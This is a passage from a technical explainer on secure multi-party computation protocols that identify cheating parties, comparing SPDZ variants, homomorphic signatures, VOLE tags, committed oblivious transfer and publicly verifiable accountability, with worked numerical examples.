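A party can also cheat during the MAC check itself, as with the false 77 in the earlier example. In Spini and Fehr's version, the parties broadcast everything they contribute to this check, and commitments from preprocessing cover those numbers too. For each party, the others check four commitments, one to its share of the combined value and three to numbers from the MAC check. This takes a lot of computation because two of the four, including the one to the share, depend on many older encryptions. But a cheater who forces the parties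 to do this computation is identified to all of them.

### What a new king achieves

Every conflict puts the current king on the list of suspects, and no suspect can become king again. The whole run therefore has at most *n* repeats, however many parties are corrupted. Each repeat covers about 1/*n* of the circuit, so together the repeats can at most double the work. Without the division into blocks, the parties would have to repeat the whole circuit after each conflict.

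If the cheaters run out of disputes, the honest parties still get the correct result. If every party ends up on the list, the protocol stops. An honest party gets onto the list only through a dispute with a corrupted party, and it knows that it told the truth, so by then every honest party knows at least one cheater.

But the honest parties may know different cheaters. Suppose Parties 1 and 2 are honest, and Parties 3 and 4 are corrupted. Party 1 is king for the first block, and Party 3 gives two different values for the same share. Party 2 becomes king for the repeat, and Party 4 does the same. All four are now suspects. Party 1 knows that Party 3 cheated, and Party 2 knows that Party 4 cheated. But Party 1 can't tell whether Party 2 or Party 4 lied in the second dispute, and Party 2 can't tell whether Party 1 or Party 3 lied in the first.

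Spini and Fehr call this *identification without agreement*. If the parties open their commitments, the result is *identification with agreement*. Identification without agreement does not achieve identifiable abort, and an attacker that controls at least two parties can choose this outcome.

If there is only one cheater, all honest parties name the same one, but they may be unable to prove it to an outsider. Suppose that in a three-party computation, Party 2 has a dispute with Party 1 and then with Party 3. If Parties 1 and 3 are honest, both know that Party 2 cheated. But if they are corrupted, they could make the same accusations against an honest Party 2, so an outsider couldn't tell which side was lying.

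### Cheating at input and output

The same approach works when a party shares its input. The others send the owner their shares of the random mask *r* through a king, along with extra tags that the owner can check. If the check fails, the parties broadcast their shares of *r*, which is harmless because the owner has not yet used *r* to hide anything. If this leads to accusations, the parties choose a new king and try again. Otherwise they open the commitments, and if every share is correct, the owner must have lied about the check failing.

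At output, all parties broadcast their shares of the result instead of sending them to a king, then run the modified MAC check. If the check fails, they proceed directly to checking the commitments. Without a king, the parties can't disagree about what someone sent to it, so the honest parties always agree on who cheated.

In standard SPDZ, the most worrying cheater is one who learns the correct result and then spoils the run. This can happen only once the parties have begun to reveal the result, and at that stage Spini and Fehr's protocol identifies the cheater to everyone. If the run stops without agreement on who cheated, it stops earlier, before anyone has learned the result. Forcing such a stop is therefore useful mainly to someone who wants to prevent the computation from finishing.

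Spini and Fehr prove that their protocol either produces the correct result or identifies cheaters in one of the two ways, if the attacker can't break the encryption. For three parties, three million gates and a 64-bit prime, their formula puts the chance of an error at about one in 1.5 trillion. They don't determine whether SPDZ can always reach agreement without becoming slower when everyone is honest, but they think this would be hard to achieve.

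### Signatures that survive addition

In the 2016 protocol by Orsini and colleagues, the parties always reach agreement. The protocol builds on the older design by Bendlin and others, but replaces the separate tags on each share with one signature that all parties can check, because the separate tags can't settle an accusation.

The signatures have to be *linearly homomorphic*, which means that anyone who holds signatures on two numbers can compute a valid signature on their sum or difference. Preprocessing could supply Party 2 with signatures on 50 and 15, for example, but during a multiplication Party 2 has to send the difference, 35. Ordinary digital signatures on 50 and 15 can't be combined into a signature on 35, and the parties can't prepare that signature in advance because they don't yet know which shares they will add or subtract. Orsini and her co-authors gave the first definitions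 and the first construction of linearly homomorphic signatures that are secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

A simplified scheme for three parties shows how signatures of this kind can work. Preprocessing fixes a secret line for Party 2, such as *A*(*v*) = 5 + 3*v*, and a fresh secret line for each of its shares. For the share 50, let this be *B*(*v*) = 9 + 2*v*. The signature on 50 is the line

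*S*(*v*) = 50*A*(*v*) + *B*(*v*),

which is 57 + 51*v* modulo 101. Party 2 gets *S* but does not learn *A* or *B*. Each of the other parties gets one secret point and the values of *A* and *B* at that point:

| | Secret point | Value of *A* | Value of *B* | Value expected for 50 | Value expected for 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 7 | 26 | 23 | 10 | 36 |
| Party 3 | 20 | 65 | 49 | 67 | 31 |

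To open its share, Party 2 announces 50 and the line *S*. Party 1 computes 50 × 26 + 23, which is 10 modulo 101, and finds that *S* is also 10 at the point 7. In Party 3's check, both values are 67. If Party 2 announces 51 with the same line, Party 1 computes 36 and Party 3 computes 31. These don't match the values of *S*, so both parties reject the share.

Party 2 could try to make the others disagree by changing the line so that it still passes Party 3's check but fails Party 1's. But a changed line crosses the original in at most one point, and Party 2 doesn't know that Party 3's point is 20. Its chance of success is about one in a hundred here, and negligible with a 64-bit prime. With more parties, the signature must contain more numbers, because colluding parties could otherwise pool their values of *A*, reconstruct the line and forge signatures.

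Combining signatures takes only addition and subtraction. Suppose Party 2's signature on 15, its share of *a*, is the line 4 + 49*v*. Subtracting this from 57 + 51*v* gives 53 + 2*v*, which is a valid signature on 35. Party 1 subtracts 58, its value of *B* for the share 15, from 23 to get 66 modulo 101. It then checks that 35 × 26 + 66 and 53 + 2 × 7 both equal 67 modulo 101. The parties can check any combination of shares this way, so they can check many openings at once.

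All honest parties reach the same verdict because each checks the same share and signature and doesn't have to trust anyone else's word. *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* (2023) uses a related kind of signature and calls this property *consistency*, meaning that an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a signature that one honest party accepts and another rejects, even after seeing many valid signatures. Swanson (2011) gives conditions under which a signer can't deny such a signature and one party can pass it on to another.

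Outsiders can't verify these signatures because they have no secret point at which to check them. The signatures also use up key material, since every share in the simplified scheme needs its own line *B*, which preprocessing has to supply.

If Party 2 sends a bad signature to Party 1 alone, Party 1 can demand that Party 2 broadcast the share. Party 2 must then broadcast a share that everyone accepts, or everyone names it as the cheater. Baum and colleagues note in their comparison of such protocols that corrupted parties can abuse this rule to force broadcasts. This slows the protocol but doesn't prevent identification. The number of messages per multiplication grows with *n*², whereas in Spini and Fehr's protocol it grows with *n*.

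### Preprocessing must identify cheaters too

Both protocols can identify cheaters in the online phase because preprocessing has given the parties correct shares, together with commitments or signatures. But a cheater can also make preprocessing fail, and the parties then have nothing to compute with.

In SPDZ's original preprocessing, each party encrypts its shares of *a* and *b*. The parties combine the encryptions into an encryption of the product *ab*, then jointly decrypt a masked version of it to obtain shares of *c*. Each party contributes a piece of the decryption, computed from its share of the decryption key. If Party 2 contributes a false piece, *c* is wrong. The parties detect the error when they sacrifice another triple to test this one, but they can't tell whose piece was false.

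To identify Party 2, they would need a *zero-knowledge proof* with every piece. The proof would show that a party computed its piece correctly, without revealing its share of the decryption key. Decryption with such proofs is called *verifiable decryption*, and it is inefficient for the lattice-based encryption that SPDZ uses.

Baum and colleagues mainly criticize the preprocessing in both protocols. They say that the preprocessing by Orsini and colleagues takes at least *n* times as much computation as preprocessing without identification. It also relies on methods for identifying cheaters in lattice-based cryptography that they consider far from practical. Spini and Fehr's preprocessing would need the same methods to identify cheaters.

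Baum and Scholl helped design the 2016 signature protocol, so they are partly criticizing their own work. They also have a reason to stress the problem, because they are presenting a new protocol that avoids it. But Cohen and colleagues, who developed a competing protocol, also say that identification adds substantial overhead in earlier constructions, and they list zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic methods among the causes.

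A third protocol has a similar weakness. *Catching MPC Cheaters* (Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, 2016) aims to identify every party that deviates, using Pedersen commitments. Baum and colleagues object that the parties have to generate all the commitments during preprocessing, and that the commitments restrict which finite fields the computation can use.

The criticism applies more strongly to Spini and Fehr's protocol. Orsini and her co-authors offer a slow way to identify cheaters in both phases, whereas Spini and Fehr's theorem covers only the online phase. A party that sabotages the preprocessing in Spini and Fehr's protocol remains anonymous and can do it again at the next attempt. Adding the missing proofs would also make the protocol much less appealing, since Spini and Fehr set out to identify cheaters with almost no overhead when everyone is honest. Their method also can't simply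 switch to MASCOT's faster preprocessing, which doesn't produce the encryptions that serve as commitments.

The parties can also identify a cheater during preprocessing without proofs about encryption. They haven't used their inputs yet, so if a run fails, they can safely reveal everything they did in it instead of proving every step in advance.

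## Naming the cheater by opening secret randomness after a failure

A party's messages in a protocol depend on its input, the messages it has received and its random choices, the full list of which is its *random tape*. Anyone who knows the input, the tape and the messages received can recompute what the party should have sent, and a signature proves what it actually sent. Together, the tape and the signature settle disputes that neither could settle alone, such as the earlier one over whether Party 2 sent the king 35 or 36.

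Another family of protocols relies on this. Each party commits to its tape at the start, and the parties then run a fast ordinary protocol without checking one another's shares individually. They open the tapes only if the run fails, and then look for the first message that doesn't match them.

### The older route: proving every step

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1987 how to identify cheaters without opening any tapes. In Cohen and colleagues' description of the method, the parties commit to their inputs and toss coins jointly, so that each party holds a committed tape it couldn't choose. The parties then run a semi-honest protocol over a broadcast channel. Each message includes a zero-knowledge proof that the sender computed it correctly from its committed input and tape. A party whose proof is missing or false is the cheater. Because the tapes stay secret, the method also works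 on private inputs.

The proofs take a lot of computation because each one covers the whole calculation behind a message. If the message is an encryption of 50, the proof must cover every step of the encryption algorithm. Cryptographers call this *non-black-box* use of encryption, since the proof depends on the algorithm's inner workings and not just its inputs and outputs. Honest parties must also make and check these proofs in every run, even when nobody cheats.

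### The 2014 compiler

The compiler that Ishai and colleagues published in 2014 still uses proofs in the online phase, but relies on sealed tapes in preprocessing.

In the online phase, each party broadcasts its messages and proves them correct using *MPC in the head*. The prover simulates a group of servers that jointly check its claim, and commits to a record of each server's part in the computation. The other parties then pick fewer than a third of the servers at random, and the prover opens those servers' records. If the claim was false, either many records contain errors or some contradict each other, so a large enough sample almost certainly exposes the prover. The records of so few servers reveal nothing about an honest prover's secret.

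These proofs use randomness that is correlated across all *n* parties, which preprocessing has to supply. In this compiler, the parties commit to their random tapes, run a protocol that is secure with ordinary abort, and open the tapes if it fails, all without any proofs.

Every message, even a private one, must be on the public record so that all parties reach the same verdict. Suppose Party 2 wants to send 50 to Party 3 alone. It takes a mask, say 30, from its committed tape, broadcasts the sum, 80, and opens the commitment to the mask only to Party 3. If Party 3 complains that the opening failed, Party 2 must broadcast the mask. After a failed run, opening the tapes reveals all the masks, so every party can read and recompute the whole exchange.

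### Why the tapes must stay sealed once inputs exist

Tapes opened during preprocessing reveal only random numbers, which the parties throw away after a failure.

The online phase is different because opening the secret randomness would reveal the parties' inputs. Suppose Party 1 shares its input, 20, with the mask 60. It announces 20 − 60, which is 61 modulo 101. If the parties later opened the tapes from which they made the mask, anyone could add 60 to 61 and get 20. A cheater could then make a run fail on purpose to read everybody's input. That would be worse than standard SPDZ, where a failed run leaves the honest inputs private.

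### The obstacle in the proof

Opening the tapes seems safe in preprocessing, but its safety is hard to prove. After a failed run, the simulator in the security proof must show the attacker tapes for the honest parties that match all the messages the simulator has already faked.

The simulator can easily explain some messages afterwards. If it has broadcast 80 as a masked number, it can present it as 50 with the mask 30, or as 20 with the mask 60. If it has sent an encryption of 0 in place of an encryption of 50, the attacker can't tell the difference while the encryption stays closed. But once the random tape has to be opened, the simulator can't explain the encryption, because no random string turns an encryption of 0 into an encryption of 50.

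The attacker can also make the run fail after seeing its own output from preprocessing. In the imaginary world the trusted party chose that output, so the simulator would need tapes for the honest parties that produce it. Ishai and his co-authors avoid this by having the parties first compute signed shares of the output. If the run fails before the parties announce these shares, the attacker hasn't seen an output, and the simulator can choose one that fits the tapes. If a party instead withholds its share at the announcement, or announces one without a valid signature, the others name it without opening any tapes.

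The simulator must still produce random tapes consistent with the earlier messages. A proof of *adaptive security* shows that it can. An adaptive attacker can take over parties in the middle of a run and see each new victim's tape, so the simulator must be able to produce a matching tape at any moment. The 2014 compiler therefore requires adaptively secure oblivious transfer. Simpler oblivious transfer protocols have only *static* security, which covers attackers that choose their victims before the run. Ishai and colleagues left open whether static security would be enough.

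Without a simulator, nobody has shown that the opened tapes are harmless. This does not imply that an attack exists, but it is a poor basis for publishing secret randomness.

*Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem with a simulator that runs the honest parties' real program on real tapes, so there is nothing to explain when they are opened. The simulator learns the attacker's secret values from commitments that the parties make alongside the computation. However, the protocol uses garbled circuits, which are encrypted circuits that work on single bits, rather than SPDZ's arithmetic on large numbers. Two teams solved the problem for that arithmetic and presented their protocols together at the Crypto conference in 2024.

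### Tags from VOLE

In *Cheater Identification on a Budget*, Baum and colleagues commit each party to its shares with pairwise tags. These come from *vector oblivious linear evaluation*, or VOLE, a two-party protocol that produces long lists of tags with little communication. One party, the sender, ends up with a number *u* and its tag *w*. The receiver ends up with a key, consisting of Δ and *v*, such that

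*w* = *u*Δ + *v*.

The receiver uses the same Δ for all of the sender's numbers, but has a new *v* for each one.

Suppose Party 2, the sender, has the number 50, and Party 1 holds Δ = 40 and *v* = 17. The tag is 50 × 40 + 17 = 2017, or 98 modulo 101. To open its number, Party 2 sends 50 and 98, and Party 1 repeats the calculation.

If Party 2 wants to pass off 51 as its number, it needs the tag 51 × 40 + 17, which is 37 modulo 101. The difference between the two tags is 37 − 98, or 40 modulo 101, and this is Δ. In general, anyone with valid tags *w* and *w*′ for two different numbers *u* and *u*′ can compute

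Δ = (*w* − *w*′) / (*u* − *u*′).

A party that could forge a tag would therefore know Δ, but the protocol never reveals Δ to that party. The party can only guess, and it succeeds with probability 1/101 here and with negligible probability in a large field.

These tags still work when the tagged numbers are added or subtracted. If Party 2 also holds 15 with the tag 100, and Party 1's *v* for that number is 5, then Party 2 can open the difference, 35, with the tag 98 − 100, which is 99 modulo 101. Party 1 subtracts its two values of *v* to get 12, and checks that 35 × 40 + 12 is also 99 modulo 101.

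VOLE produces tags on random numbers, but Party 2 can convert them into tags on numbers it chooses. To commit to 12 instead of 50, Party 2 broadcasts 12 − 50, which is 63 modulo 101. Party 1 then replaces *v* with 17 − 40 × 63, which is 22 modulo 101. The old tag, 98, is now correct for 12.

Party 2 must commit to the same numbers with every other party. It generates them from a short random seed, which it should use in every VOLE run. To check that it did, the parties draw random coefficients and Party 2 opens a sum of all its numbers weighted by those coefficients. The sum includes an extra random number that hides the others. If Party 2 used inconsistent numbers, it passes this check with probability of about one divided by the field size.

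### Only the receivers open their tapes

If Party 2 opens 51 with the tag 98, Party 1 rejects it. Because of the 2012 impossibility theorem, pairwise tags alone aren't enough to identify the cheater, so Baum and colleagues also use the record of how the parties made the tags.

Before a VOLE run, every party commits to its random tape. During the run, each party signs every message it sends, together with the round number and the names of the sender and recipient. A recipient that gets no message, or one with an invalid signature, complains publicly. The sender must then broadcast the signed message, or everyone names the sender as the cheater. A corrupted party can abuse this rule to force broadcasts, as it can in the 2016 protocol by Orsini and colleagues.

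The VOLE receivers have no private inputs, since their keys are random. Only the sender has a private input, which might be a share of a patient's data, so the protocol never requires the sender to open its random tape.

If a receiver, Party 1, stops the run, it publishes the messages it received and opens its tape for this sender's commitments. Everyone can then recompute Party 1's key and check whether an honest receiver would have stopped. In the example, they find Δ = 40 and *v* = 17, see that 98 is the wrong tag for 51, and name Party 2. If Party 2 had honestly sent 50 and Party 1 had pretended its *v* was 18, the recomputation would still give 17, and everyone would name Party 1. An honest receiver stops only when the sender has cheated, so what it reveals about the sender's number needs no protection.

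Publishing everything isn't safe when the sender stops the run. The sender may be honest, and the other honest receivers may hold private results that it sent them. The parties therefore give their evidence to the sender first:

1. Every receiver privately sends the sender its record and opens its tape to it. If a receiver refuses, the sender complains, and the receiver must publish both or be named.
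2. The sender recomputes each receiver's messages and looks for one that differs from what it received.
3. The sender publishes the part of its own record that concerns the suspected receiver. That receiver must publish its record and open its tape to everyone.
4. All parties repeat the comparison and name the cheater. If the sender publishes no evidence, they name the sender.

A corrupted sender could start this procedure just to collect the honest receivers' tapes. It would then have to produce evidence against another party or be named as the cheater, and it can't produce evidence against an honest party without forging a signature.

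This procedure gives identifiable abort for the commitments even after they contain private inputs. It requires the parties to keep their preprocessing records into the online phase, because a false tag sent during that phase may require them to re-examine the VOLE run that produced the key.

### Committed triples and the sacrifice check

The parties also need multiplication triples. Computing *c* = *ab* from three shares of *a* and three of *b* requires adding nine products. Each party can compute one of these alone, but the other six each combine shares held by two different parties. Baum and colleagues generate the triples with an ordinary protocol that is secure with abort, to which they add committed tapes and signed messages. This protocol produces shares without tags. Each party then commits to its shares using the VOLE tags, and the parties check the triples by sacrificing half of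 them, as in SPDZ.

If the triple protocol fails, all parties reveal the random tapes they used in it and publish the messages they received. Each party then replays the run. If the replay shows that Party 2 should have sent 35 to Party 3, but Party 3's record contains a 36 signed by Party 2, then Party 2 cheated. If the 36 has no valid signature, Party 3 cheated, because an honest party would have complained when the message arrived.

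A party can also run the triple protocol correctly and then commit to a false share. Suppose Party 2's share of *c* is 12 but it commits to 13. In the earlier example, this changes *c* from 41 to 42, and the sacrifice check gives the random number *t* instead of zero. The parties open their tapes as before, find no false message, and then open the committed shares. The tapes show that Party 2 should hold 12, but its commitment contains 13.

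All parties can open their tapes for the triples because they haven't used any of the triples yet. Once the triples pass the check, the online phase needs nothing new. If a tag is wrong, the parties can identify the cheater from the receivers' tapes.

### Online extractability instead of adaptive security

Protecting the sender's tape also makes the proof easier. A simulator has to fake the honest parties' messages and work out the attacker's actual inputs so that it can pass them to the trusted party.

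If the sender is corrupted, the honest parties are all receivers and have no inputs, so the simulator can run their real program on real tapes and open those tapes whenever the protocol requires it. If the sender is honest, the simulator has to fake messages. But then no honest receiver has reason to stop, so the simulator never has to publish an honest party's tape. To accuse a cheating receiver, an honest sender publishes only messages that the receiver sent.

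The simulator still has to learn a corrupted sender's inputs while running the honest receivers' normal program. Baum and colleagues call a protocol *online-extractable* if the simulator can do this with only unnoticeable changes to the protocol's public setup. For example, in some oblivious transfer protocols the receiver encrypts its choice using a public random string. The simulator can generate that string together with a secret trapdoor that decrypts the choice. The string looks normal to the attacker, and the rest of the protocol runs as usual.

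Online extractability seems easier to achieve than adaptive security, and the paper shows that a known VOLE protocol already has it. Ordinary security doesn't guarantee it, however. In the authors' counterexample, the parties generate the public string with a separate secure computation, so the simulator can't plant a trapdoor. The authors call this example somewhat contrived and suspect, without proof, that all natural protocols may be online-extractable.

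### Committed oblivious transfer

Cohen and colleagues have the parties commit to the inputs they use in each small building block. After a failure, the parties reveal those inputs in a fixed order instead of opening the tapes and replaying messages. Cohen and colleagues call this *vindicating release*, because honest parties reveal values to clear themselves.

The smallest building block is oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets the one it chooses. Other parties can't check an ordinary transfer. In the new version, *sender-committed oblivious transfer*, the sender is publicly committed to both messages and can later open them to everyone. The other parties only listen. If the messages are unpredictable, the receiver is also committed to its choice, because it knows only the message it chose.

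To build this, the team modifies an existing protocol in which the sender encrypts both messages. The sender broadcasts the encryptions and, if it later has to open them, reveals the messages with a short zero-knowledge proof that they match the encryptions. Revealing the random strings used for encryption would be simpler, but the simulator would again have the problem of explaining an encryption it has already sent. This method needs proofs only when a party opens its messages, unlike the 1987 method.

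Two parties can use such transfers to multiply secret numbers. Suppose Party 1 holds 7 and Party 2 holds 5, which is 101 in binary. For each binary digit of Party 2's number, Party 1 picks a random mask and offers two messages. The message for the digit 0 is the negative of the mask, and the message for the digit 1 is 7 minus the mask.

| Place value | Party 2's digit | Party 1's mask | Message for 0 | Message for 1 | Party 2 receives |
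|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 81 | 88 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 71 | 78 | 78 |

Each party multiplies its numbers by the place values and adds the results. Party 1 gets 10 + 2 × 20 + 4 × 30, which is 69 modulo 101. Party 2 gets 98 + 2 × 81 + 4 × 78, which is 67 modulo 101. These are shares of the product, since 69 + 67 is 35 modulo 101.

Party 1 can cheat by changing one of its messages, for example by offering 89 instead of 88 in the second row. The protocol checks the messages that Party 2 receives. Here Party 2 chose the other message, so the check passes, but it would have failed if Party 2's digit had been 1. Party 1 therefore learns a digit of Party 2's number by seeing whether the run continues. To protect its number, Party 2 encodes it in a longer, randomized string of digits, so that learning a few of them reveals nothing useful.

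### Who reveals first

If the check fails, either Party 1 sent inconsistent messages or Party 2 is accusing it falsely. The parties settle this in a fixed order:

1. Party 2 commits to the messages it says it received.
2. Party 1 opens all its pairs of messages.
3. Everyone checks whether Party 1 used the same number throughout. In the table, the two messages in every row differ by 7. If a row doesn't fit, everyone names Party 1, and Party 2 reveals nothing.
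4. If Party 1 is cleared, Party 2 opens its commitment, which shows the digits it chose. If it had accused Party 1, everyone now names Party 2.

Party 2 has to commit first because, once it has seen both messages in each pair, it could claim to have chosen either one.

The proof requires Party 1 to open its messages before Party 2 does. When an attacker controls Party 1 and changes a message, the simulator must decide whether the check fails. That depends on one of Party 2's digits, which the simulator doesn't have, so it makes one up. If it later had to reveal Party 2's real number, it would need an encoding of that number that contains the made-up digits. Finding one is a *subset-sum problem*, which means picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The attacker can influence the problem, and the team knows of no efficient way to solve it in this form.

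With the fixed order, the simulator never has to solve a problem the attacker has influenced. Everyone finds out in step 3 if Party 1 changed a message, and otherwise the simulator made up no digits and can easily find an encoding. Cohen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this multiplication protocol is not adaptively secure. It can still identify cheaters, so doing this by opening secrets seems to require less than the 2014 compiler did.

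### From revealed inputs back to standard identifiable abort

In the example, clearing Party 1 reveals its number, 7. Cohen and colleagues therefore define a weaker guarantee, *input-revealing identifiable abort*. As usual, the attacker can stop the run only by identifying a corrupted party. But if it does, the trusted party gives the attacker the honest parties' inputs and any random numbers the trusted party has drawn.

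This would be unacceptable for a computation on medical records. In preprocessing, however, the inputs to each multiplication are random numbers that the parties discard after a failure. Revealing them does no harm, so the weaker guarantee amounts to standard identifiable abort for preprocessing as a whole.

To apply this to MASCOT, the team splits the preprocessing into the multiplications between pairs of parties and the steps that combine the results into triples with tags, then replaces the multiplications with committed ones. If anything fails, the parties open their inputs to the multiplications and look for the inconsistency. The combining steps use only random numbers and arithmetic, so the simulator can easily calculate values that match the messages it has sent.

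The online phase must protect real inputs. For this phase, the protocol uses an observation by Baum and colleagues that, with pairwise tags, the parties only have to reveal keys. If Party 1 rejects a tag from Party 2, Party 1 opens its key for Party 2's shares. Preprocessing has committed Party 1 to that key, so it can't invent another one, and the other parties can check the tag themselves.

Both teams return to the design by Bendlin and others that SPDZ replaced, in which every share has tags under the other parties' keys. Cohen and his co-authors can also produce SPDZ's single tags, but in computations on private inputs they can identify cheaters efficiently only with pairwise tags. The single-tag version still helps when some companies produce triples for others, because it exposes a company that sabotages production.

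### Each team's case against the other

The first of Baum and colleagues' two arguments for their own protocol is that it computes directly on private inputs, whereas the rival method only produces random material. The 2014 compiler's online phase would need at least *n* times as much of that material. This was a fair objection to the 2023 version of the rival paper, which they cite. It no longer applies to the conference version, which has a direct online phase based on Baum and colleagues' own observation about keys.

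Their second argument is that identifying the cheater adds almost no communication to their preprocessing when everyone is honest, compared with roughly 50% for the rival protocol. They concede that an attacker can force all of their protocol's messages onto the broadcast channel, but the rival protocol broadcasts everything from the start.

Cohen and colleagues object that the protocol by Baum and his co-authors is a single block tied to one hardness assumption, *learning parity with noise*, the assumption that it is hard to solve linear equations when some of the answers are wrong. Cohen and colleagues' own building blocks are separate, reusable and compatible with several assumptions. Their objection to the single assumption is weaker than it sounds, because although Baum and his co-authors rely on it for their most efficient version, they also outline one that uses oblivious transfer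 instead, and their method for identifying cheaters works with any suitable sender-receiver protocol.

Flexibility is a stronger argument, because vindicating release can be added to specialized protocols such as threshold signing, where the parties need to keep using the same key after a failed attempt. Cohen and his co-authors also expect their protocol to be faster for small computations, but accept that the other protocol scales better to large ones. Neither team has published timings of a working implementation to support its claims about speed, so choosing between the protocols for a given computation still depends on calculated performance estimates.

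## Evidence that outsiders can check

When a run fails under the protocols described so far, the participants learn who cheated. Outsiders such as voters, customers or a court need evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's word, because corrupted participants may accuse an innocent one. This goal is called *accountability*, which Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022) describe in *AUC* as undeniable cryptographic proof of misbehaviour.

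The idea of computations that outsiders can verify began with two-party protocols for *covert security*, a weaker model in which a protocol catches a cheater only with some fixed probability. The protocols below are designed to catch cheaters almost every time.

### What an outsider needs

The evidence starts with a *bulletin board*, a public and permanent record of messages. In the 2020 paper by Baum and colleagues, the board stores each message with its sender and a single-use identifier. Anyone can read and check the record later, even if they were offline during the run. Private messages also go on the board, in committed or encrypted form, because an outsider can't judge a message that wasn't recorded.

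The board has to show everyone the same record and accept honest parties' messages on time. If its operator could drop a message from Party 2, outsiders would wrongly blame Party 2 for going silent.

Outsiders must also be able to check the messages without a secret key. In the VOLE example, Party 1 checked Party 2's share with the key Δ = 40 and *v* = 17. An outsider doesn't have this key, and if Party 1 reveals it, the outsider needs proof that it is the real one. An ordinary commitment avoids this problem because anyone can check whether a number and a random string match it.

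Finally, the evidence must never implicate an honest party, even if all the others conspire against it. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this requirement with a *judge*, an algorithm that reads only the public record. The judge returns a list of cheaters and either the result or an abort. Except with negligible probability, the list must contain no honest party, and any result must be correct. If the judge returns an abort, the list must contain at least as many parties as it takes to cause one. Anybody can run the judge, so a court doesn't have to rely on the participants' reading of the record.

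### Pedersen commitments, and verdicts when nobody is honest

MPC protocols for a dishonest majority usually assume that at least one party is honest. If all parties are corrupted, they can pool their shares and read every input. But clients who give their data to a group of servers may trust none of them and still want to know whether the result is correct. Rivinius and colleagues call a guarantee *strong* if it holds even when every computing party is corrupted. They write that, to their knowledge, the protocol by Cunningham and colleagues was the only earlier efficient two-phase protocol with strong publicly identifiable abort.

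That protocol uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number *x*, a party picks a random *r* and publishes

*gˣhʳ*,

where *g* and *h* are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, and dividing gives one to the difference. As with the encryptions in Spini and Fehr's protocol, outsiders can therefore calculate a commitment to every share that a party should send later, and test the announced share against it.

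The commitments bind a party only if it doesn't know the number *k* for which *h* = *gᵏ*. Suppose exponents are taken modulo 101 and Party 2 knows that *k* is 10. It commits to 50 with *r* = 7, so the exponent of *g* is 50 + 10 × 7, which is 19 modulo 101. It can later claim that it committed to 51 with *r* = 17, because 51 + 10 × 17 is also 19 modulo 101. Finding *k* from *g* and *h* is the *discrete logarithm problem*, which is hard for ordinary computers in a well-chosen group.

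If the parties chose *g* and *h* themselves, they could choose *k* first. When all parties are corrupted, no honest party can prevent this, so the values must come from a *common reference string*, public random data that no party controls. The 2022 proof by Rivinius and colleagues also relies on commitment parameters from such a string to ensure that verdicts hold even if every party is corrupted.

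Cunningham and colleagues keep SPDZ's fast check and use commitments to the shares only if it fails. Each share has its own commitment, so an outside auditor can name every party that deviated, not just one. An earlier protocol by Baum and others (2014) let an auditor check the result but didn't identify who had falsified it.

Their protocol also offers *openability*, which lets a designated coalition of parties recover the inputs. Investigators could use it when they suspect that someone entered false data, since an ordinary verdict covers only whether the parties computed correctly. But the coalition could also read the honest parties' secrets, so everyone has to trust that it won't form without good reason.

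The main practical drawback is that Pedersen commitments require raising numbers to large powers, which takes much longer than the additions and multiplications that make SPDZ fast.

### Making a garbled circuit readable to outsiders

The 2020 protocol by Baum and colleagues avoids such public-key operations outside the setup. It handles Boolean circuits, which compute on single bits, and it suits slow networks because the number of communication rounds doesn't grow with the depth of the circuit.

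In a garbled circuit, a random mask hides the bit on each wire. Each party has two secret keys for every wire, one for a masked 0 and one for a masked 1. As the parties evaluate the circuit, they see only one of each party's two keys on each wire. The sequence of keys they see is called the *active path*.

If a party has garbled a gate falsely, the parties use the active path to find the first faulty gate. They then open commitments to parts of that gate, calculate what each party should have contributed, and compare this with what it sent. A participant can recognize the active path by comparing the visible keys with its own two keys for each wire. An outsider doesn't have those keys, and the parties can't publish them all because that would reveal the private inputs they have already entered. They could announce the path, but the outsider wouldn't know whose announcement to believe.

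Baum and colleagues solve this by making every key for a masked 0 end in 0 and every key for a masked 1 end in 1. The last bit shows which key is in use, but the mask still hides the true bit. Each party *i* has a secret string *Rᵢ* that ends in 1, and XORs it with its key for a masked 0 to get its key for a masked 1.

A corrupted party might choose keys with the wrong last bits, so the parties test random combinations of all their committed keys. Extra random strings hide everything in these combinations except the last bit. A party with wrong keys passes each test with probability at most one half, so its chance of passing all 40 tests is less than one in a trillion.

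Preprocessing also needs a public check. If preprocessing fails, the parties open their random tapes, and the outsider runs an algorithm that compares the tapes with the messages on the board. In the 2014 compiler by Ishai and colleagues, the corresponding check also needed the complete view of one honest party, but an outsider can't tell which parties are honest. Baum and colleagues remove that requirement and call the property *public detectability*.

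Outsiders can then reach the same verdict as the honest participants, provided at least one participant is honest. The proof relies on this condition because, to turn a 0 into a 1 unnoticed, an attacker has to change an honest party's key by exactly *Rᵢ*, which it would have to guess. If all parties are corrupted, they know every *Rᵢ*, and the argument no longer works.

### Lattice commitments and threshold shares

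The 2022 protocol by Rivinius and colleagues again uses SPDZ's arithmetic and again gives verdicts that hold when every server is corrupted. Its commitments are based on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. They need only additions and multiplications and work well with BGV, the lattice-based encryption that SPDZ can use in preprocessing.

Each server holds its own shares, the random strings for its commitments, and the commitments to everyone else's shares. The judge has only the commitments, and applies every addition and multiplication formula in the computation to them. To open a share, a server posts it on the board with its random string, and the judge checks whether they match the commitment it has calculated.

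Lattice commitments complicate this because they are binding only as long as the numbers in the random string stay small. The multiplication formula multiplies commitments by ε and δ, which can be any numbers in the field, so the numbers in the random string grow. Rivinius and colleagues found that the commitment scheme they started from lost its security after a single such multiplication, and they had to redesign it. In the new version, each product gets its commitment from a fresh triple, so a long chain of multiplications causes no problem. Only the number of additions and other linear steps between multiplications matters.

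Servers must also post zero-knowledge proofs on the board to show that they carried out the critical steps of preprocessing correctly. They must do the same for the setup, in which they jointly generate the encryption key. Many earlier papers assumed that the keys were already in place.

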